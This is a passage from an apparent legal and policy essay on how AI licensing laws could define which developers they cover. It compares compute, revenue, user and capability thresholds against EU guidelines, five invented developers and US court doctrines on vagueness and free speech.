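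A developer still would not learn early whether it needed a license. The June order allows a developer to ask about a model still under development, but at the August briefing officials reportedly encouraged companies to bring models as close to release as possible. Testing late makes sense because a half-trained model can gain abilities in its final weeks of training. But the developer would then learn that it needed a license only after paying for the training, and after its own staff might have been using the model for months.

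## Whether numerical and deployment tests escape the old indeterminacy

A developer facing a capability test may not learn until late in training whether it needs a license. Counting something measurable seems to solve this. Supporters of numerical tests can also argue that it avoids the trouble courts had with "affected with a public interest":

1. The public-interest test failed because it named no observable fact.
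2. Training compute, revenue and user counts are observable facts.
3. Tests built on them are therefore determinate.
4. AI licensing therefore need not repeat the old failure.

The conclusion is mostly right, but each premise needs some correction.

### What the old test lacked

The judges who applied the public-interest test had plenty of observable facts, such as the nine firms that controlled Chicago's elevators and the six hundred elevators along the North Dakota railroad. But the phrase "public interest" did not specify which facts were enough, or in what amount.

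A test based on an observable fact can still be vague, as a case from the same period shows. An Oklahoma law required state contractors to pay laborers at least the "current rate of per diem wages in the locality". Wages are as observable as training compute, but employers paid different rates for similar work, and it was unclear how far a "locality" extended. The Supreme Court held in *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926) that the law was too vague to enforce. Justice Sutherland wrote the opinion, a year before he conceded in *Tyson* that Hale's phrase was an indefinite standard.

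A better first premise is that the public-interest test failed because it did not specify which facts, and how much of each, would be enough. A threshold of 10^26 operations specifies an amount, but a law covering any model trained with "close to" the compute of the largest run would not, although both refer to training compute, which is observable.

### Facts that depend on counting rules

The second premise holds best for revenue, which accountants already measure under established rules. Chips perform a definite number of operations, but somebody has to decide which operations count toward a particular model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) settle much of this. A developer that merges models must count the compute used to train each of them, but one that distills a model can leave out the compute used to train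 the teacher model.

These counting rules have gaps too. If a developer generates 100 samples of private synthetic data and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute used for all 100. But it need not count the compute used in a failed attempt to generate data if it discards the results. Suppose a developer uses 9.5 × 10^24 operations for its main run and 10^24 to generate a batch of text, then keeps 1 percent of the batch and calls the rest a failed experiment. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, above the EU's threshold for systemic risk, if the discarded text was part of a selection, but just over 9.5 × 10^24, below the threshold, if it was a failed experiment. The guidelines also exclude the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, so a developer could presumably publish its own data set and not count the compute used to generate it.

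These gaps are much smaller than those in the public-interest test, and officials could close each by adding a sentence to the rule. A decision on how to treat a partly discarded batch would apply to every later case like it, whereas the Supreme Court's decision on fire insurance settled very little about whether gasoline met the public-interest test.

Without a common counting method, the EU's threshold of 45 million monthly users was easy to apply to Amazon but hard to apply to Zalando. According to the General Court of the European Union's *Amazon EU Sarl v Commission* (2025), Amazon reported in February 2023 that its store had more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, and it did not argue that it had too few users when it challenged the law. Zalando's count depended on whose products a visitor had seen. After losing in court, the company complained to Euronews (2025) that the lack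 of a common methodology led to "incoherent, uneven application of the law".

A test may also depend on a fact that only the developer can observe. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on self-reported compute figures. None has an independent technical way to confirm a total or to find a run that a developer hasn't disclosed. Bommasani and colleagues list external verifiability as a separate consideration in choosing a threshold, and think that data center operators may be able to confirm compute figures. Poor verification is mainly an enforcement problem, because an honest developer can still work out whether it needs a license, but a dishonest one may get away with not applying.

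### Exceptions to the number

The third premise fails if a vague legal standard can override the numerical threshold. The EU's AI Act has several kinds of exception, which differ in how they affect a developer's ability to predict how the law will apply.

A provider whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP may argue that the model poses no systemic risk. Under the guidelines, the provider bears the burden of proof, can't cite its safeguards, and must meet its obligations while the European Commission considers the argument. This exception only slightly reduces a provider's ability to foresee whether it is covered, because it knows that it is covered unless the Commission tells it otherwise.

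The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, but the additional duties begin only when it informs the provider. The provider may learn late in a project that the duties apply, but it can't breach them before then.

A third kind of exception applies without any notice. The guidelines treat 10^23 FLOP, combined with certain kinds of output, as the usual sign of a general-purpose model. But a model that doesn't meet this criterion is still general-purpose if it "exceptionally" displays significant generality and can competently do a wide range of tasks. The provider has to recognise this for itself. The guidelines also state that a model poses systemic risk from the moment it has "high-impact capabilities", which are not defined by a fixed level. At present, a provider's duty to notify the Commission depends on compute. Read literally, the guidelines could therefore impose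 the additional duties on the developer of an excellent small model, even if it hasn't crossed a numerical threshold or received a decision.

In a licensing law, the third kind of exception would bring back much of the old uncertainty. A developer could stay within every published numerical limit and still find out later that it had needed permission. It would be better to let officials add models to the regime only by individual notice, effective from the date of that notice.

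### The judgment behind the number

Critics can also object that choosing a compute threshold requires the same judgment the threshold was meant to replace. Someone has to decide how much danger justifies a license before deciding that 10^26 operations is the right threshold.

According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), officials making this judgment would have to weigh a model's possible harms against its benefits, decide how much the cost of precautions should count, and choose how to act when they are unsure about the harms and benefits. Other industries have made such choices explicit in numerical limits, which did not come from engineering alone. Under US aviation guidance, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator considers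 a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year, and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

The best reply is that setting a number still takes judgment, but officials make that judgment once, publicly and in advance, instead of case by case. An aircraft designer can look up the figure for acceptable risk and doesn't have to guess how many deaths a court will tolerate. The same figure applies to every manufacturer, so an official can't set a stricter one for a company he dislikes.

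How well this reply works depends on how the government chose the number. The EU guidelines explain that developers typically use roughly 10^23 FLOP to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data, and list eight examples ranging from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23. According to a footnote, the figure changed after the consultation because officials dropped models below 10^23 that universities and nonprofits had trained only for research, which they thought unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover. That is a judgment about whom to regulate, but outsiders can see it and dispute it. Hooker's complaint that no government had justified 10^25 or 10^26 is fair because outsiders have much less to dispute when a government publishes a number without reasons.

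The rules for changing a compute threshold matter too. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the 2025 Senate bill that comes closest to requiring a license, uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the Secretary of Energy could propose another definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. Under the FRONTIER Act text before the U.S. House of Representatives, the Under Secretary could act alone to raise the threshold, but only through the ordinary federal procedure for regulations, in which the public can comment on a draft. Both procedures are public and give warning, whereas the NSA's benchmark is classified and the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic came without warning.

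A judgment made once can also become outdated. The Clean Air Act requires a permit to build certain large sources of pollution. Its threshold, which Bommasani and colleagues cite as an example of a numerical scope test, is 100 tons of a regulated pollutant a year for listed kinds of plant and 250 tons for others. Congress chose these figures in 1977 with pollutants such as soot and sulfur dioxide in mind. Carbon dioxide is emitted in far larger quantities, and when the Environmental Protection Agency began to regulate it, it calculated that permit applications would rise from about 800 a year to nearly 82,000. The agency tried to substitute a threshold of 100,000 tons for greenhouse gases. In *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the agency could not rewrite a clear statutory number.

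The meaning of 250 tons was clear, but the number had stopped fitting its purpose. The same could happen to 10^26 operations as algorithms improve, and the threshold would then probably cover too little. So the fourth step in the argument is correct, and a numerical AI law need not repeat the old disagreement over who is covered, but it could still cover the wrong developers. Bommasani and colleagues recommend letting officials replace the measure as well as update its value.

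### Five invented developers

Hypothetical developers can show where the tests disagree. A laboratory trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, never releases it and has no revenue. An app company trains a small distilled model with 5 × 10^23 operations, has 60 million monthly users in the EU and earns $200 million a year. A start-up takes another company's open model, trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, uses 4 × 10^24 more to make it better at finding software flaws, and sells the result to a few dozen clients.

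A company with annual revenue of $30 billion trains an office assistant with 6 × 10^25 operations and sells it to 500 businesses. An agent developer trains a model with 4 × 10^25 operations, sells access to two million people and earns $80 million a year. Its model fails a hacking test on ordinary settings but passes when it can use a thousand times as much computation per task.

The table applies a compute threshold of 10^26, the American definition of deployment, the EU's threshold of 45 million monthly users, California's revenue threshold of $500 million, and a pass mark on that hacking test.

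| Developer | Compute | Release | Users | Size | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Yes | No | No | No | Yes, but known only after training |
| App company | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Start-up | **No clear answer** | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Large company | No | Yes | **No clear answer** | Yes | No |
| Agent developer | No | Yes | No | No | **No clear answer** |

Each of these developers meets some of the tests but not others. Only the release and size tests give a clear result for all five, and neither selects developers well. The release test covers four of them, but it would also cover someone who offered a spelling checker. The size test covers only the large company, whose office assistant does not meet the hacking test.

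Whether the start-up meets the compute test depends on whose operations count, which the FRONTIER Act, like California's law, leaves unclear. The EU's one-third rule would settle the question, because the start-up added only 2 percent. A counting rule can therefore make an unclear case clear, but this one would exclude a company that has made a strong model better at hacking.

For the large company, the user test is unclear because nobody has counted the people who use its 500 customers' products. The app company's result also depends on the counting method, though it looks firmer. If the company could subtract 49 percent of its visitors, as Stripchat tried to do, its user count would fall from 60 million to about 31 million.

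The agent developer is the hardest case. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of compute rules, finds that every regime it examines attaches duties to training compute and none to run-time compute. A capability test can do better, but only if it specifies how much compute the model may use for each task. A law could, for example, set the limit at what a customer could buy for $10,000. Officials would then agree on the result, though an attacker with $1 million might still get more from the model than the test revealed.

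All five developers were chosen as hard cases. A flagship model from one of the largest companies would probably get a yes in most columns, so the choice of test matters less for the companies legislators usually have in mind than for the developers whose status they have thought least about.

### A numerical filter, then a closer look

*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) notes that researchers disagree about which test to use. Some defend compute thresholds, some reject them, and others would accept them only alongside measures tied more closely to the risk.

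Bommasani and colleagues belong to the third group. Like Heim and Koessler, they would use compute only as a first filter, if at all. They find tests based on risk evaluations and actual impact promising, but doubt that the evaluations are reliable enough yet. They caution against general measures of company size, which could miss a small but important developer such as DeepSeek and cover a huge company from another industry that is only trying out AI.

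The level of the filter determines which of the invented developers officials examine closely. At 10^26 operations, they would examine the laboratory but not the agent developer. At 10^25, they would examine the laboratory, the large company and the agent developer. They could then test the large company's assistant and exempt it, and test the agent developer's model with generous run-time computation. The lower filter would mean more work, but probably not an impossible amount. Kumar and Manning's median forecast implies about 48 new models above 10^25 in 2028, or roughly one a week.

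The start-up could still escape both filters if the law counted only its own operations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests covering such cases with several thresholds, any one of which is enough. One could measure general capability, and others could measure particular dangers such as hacking.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that companies may try to game thresholds and definitions to reduce their regulatory burden. A test that covers developers who meet either of two conditions, as Casper and colleagues proposed for compute and cost, is harder to evade than one that requires both. But it also covers more harmless companies, so it works better as a first filter than as the test for the license itself.

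If officials at the second stage need only decide that a model "warrants a license", they are applying something very like the public-interest test, and the first-stage numerical threshold only limits whom they apply it to. Bommasani and colleagues cite the EU's Annex XIII approvingly because its criteria give officials flexibility. That flexibility seems reasonable in a disclosure regime, but in a licensing regime a developer would also need to know what officials will measure and when they will decide.

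The law must also say what happens while officials are deciding. If developers have to wait, everyone above the first threshold effectively needs permission, at least for a while, and that threshold becomes the real scope test. If silence counts as permission, a busy agency will let some dangerous models through. A reasonable compromise would let a developer train a model after notifying the agency, but bar it from releasing the model or using it internally until officials had tested the model or a fixed deadline had passed. Sixty days might be enough for most models, with one extension if the agency gave written reasons. Developers would then know the longest delay in advance, though a model could still do harm during training.

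### What American courts would check

A developer could challenge a vague license requirement under the void-for-vagueness doctrine. In one of the closest precedents, the village of Hoffman Estates, Illinois, required a license to sell anything "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". A shop that sold records and smoking accessories argued that it couldn't tell which of its goods this covered. In 1982 the Supreme Court upheld the ordinance, partly because it clearly covered at least some of the shop's goods. The Court also reasoned that vagueness is easier to tolerate in economic regulation, since a business can read the law before acting and may be able to ask officials what it means.

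On that reasoning, a threshold of 10^26 operations would almost certainly survive. Even a license for "sophisticated general-purpose" models might survive, especially if an agency answered developers' questions. But the Court is stricter when a law carries criminal penalties or threatens free speech. The proposed ban on artificial superintelligence, with its penalty of up to 20 years in prison, would therefore be more vulnerable to challenge.

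The same doctrine limits sudden changes of interpretation. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Court set aside the FCC's findings against broadcasters over brief indecent material because they had aired it before the agency announced its stricter policy. An agency that gave "frontier model" a broader meaning in 2028 would have trouble punishing a company for training a model in 2027.

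Vagueness doctrine requires only a minimum of clarity, so many scope disputes would depend on how courts read the statute. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended deference to agencies on ambiguous statutes, which makes an undefined term riskier. If Congress required a license for "frontier models" without defining the term, judges would decide what it meant. The agency's view might persuade them but would not bind them, and appeals courts could disagree for years.

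Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can also expressly give an agency the power to define a term. A court then checks whether the agency has stayed within that power and given good reasons. The FRONTIER Act probably gives the Under Secretary such power to raise the compute threshold, because the Under Secretary must choose the level that he or she "determines is best calculated" to cover the right developers. A judge would probably accept a well-explained choice of 2 × 10^26 over 4 × 10^26. Judges would still have to correct a small drafting error. The bill defines a frontier developer by reference to "subsection (l)" of a section whose definitions are numbered rather than lettered. The drafters presumably meant the twelfth definition.

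Companies can also challenge a threshold set by regulation in court long after its adoption. In *Corner Post v. Board of Governors* (2024), the Court held that the usual six-year limit for such lawsuits starts when a regulation first injures the company that sues. A laboratory founded in 2035 could therefore challenge a threshold set in 2027. Congress could avoid this by writing the number into the statute or setting a shorter deadline for lawsuits.

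Free speech is the least settled of these issues. Bommasani and colleagues discuss it only for disclosure requirements, which courts are more likely to uphold if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and the burden is not undue. A license requirement is potentially more serious because courts are especially suspicious of rules that require official approval before speaking or publishing. It isn't clear whether training or releasing a model counts as speech.

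In the 1990s, US export rules required Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, to get a license before publishing the source code of an encryption program online. A federal appeals panel ruled for him in 1999, because officials had almost unlimited discretion to refuse and he had no assurance of prompt review by a court. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the court could decide, so the ruling is not binding precedent. It would still help a developer that wanted to publish a model's weights. The government could answer that nobody reads billions of weights to exchange ideas, as the panel emphasized programmers do with source code.

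The choice of scope test could affect how a court rules. A compute threshold applies regardless of what a model writes, so a court would be more likely to treat it as ordinary regulation of an industrial activity. A test of hacking ability is harder to classify, and a test of whether a model writes persuasive political messages would look much more like regulation of content. Of these, a license to publish weights is the most like a license to publish a book.

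If a court treated the license as a restraint on speech, the standard for granting it would matter as much as its scope. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to act within a short deadline, bear the burden of proof and face prompt review by a court. An AI agency with months to decide whether publishing a model's weights served the "public interest" would have trouble meeting those conditions. It also couldn't rely much on the 1943 radio decision, because developers, unlike broadcasters, can publish weights without interfering with one another.
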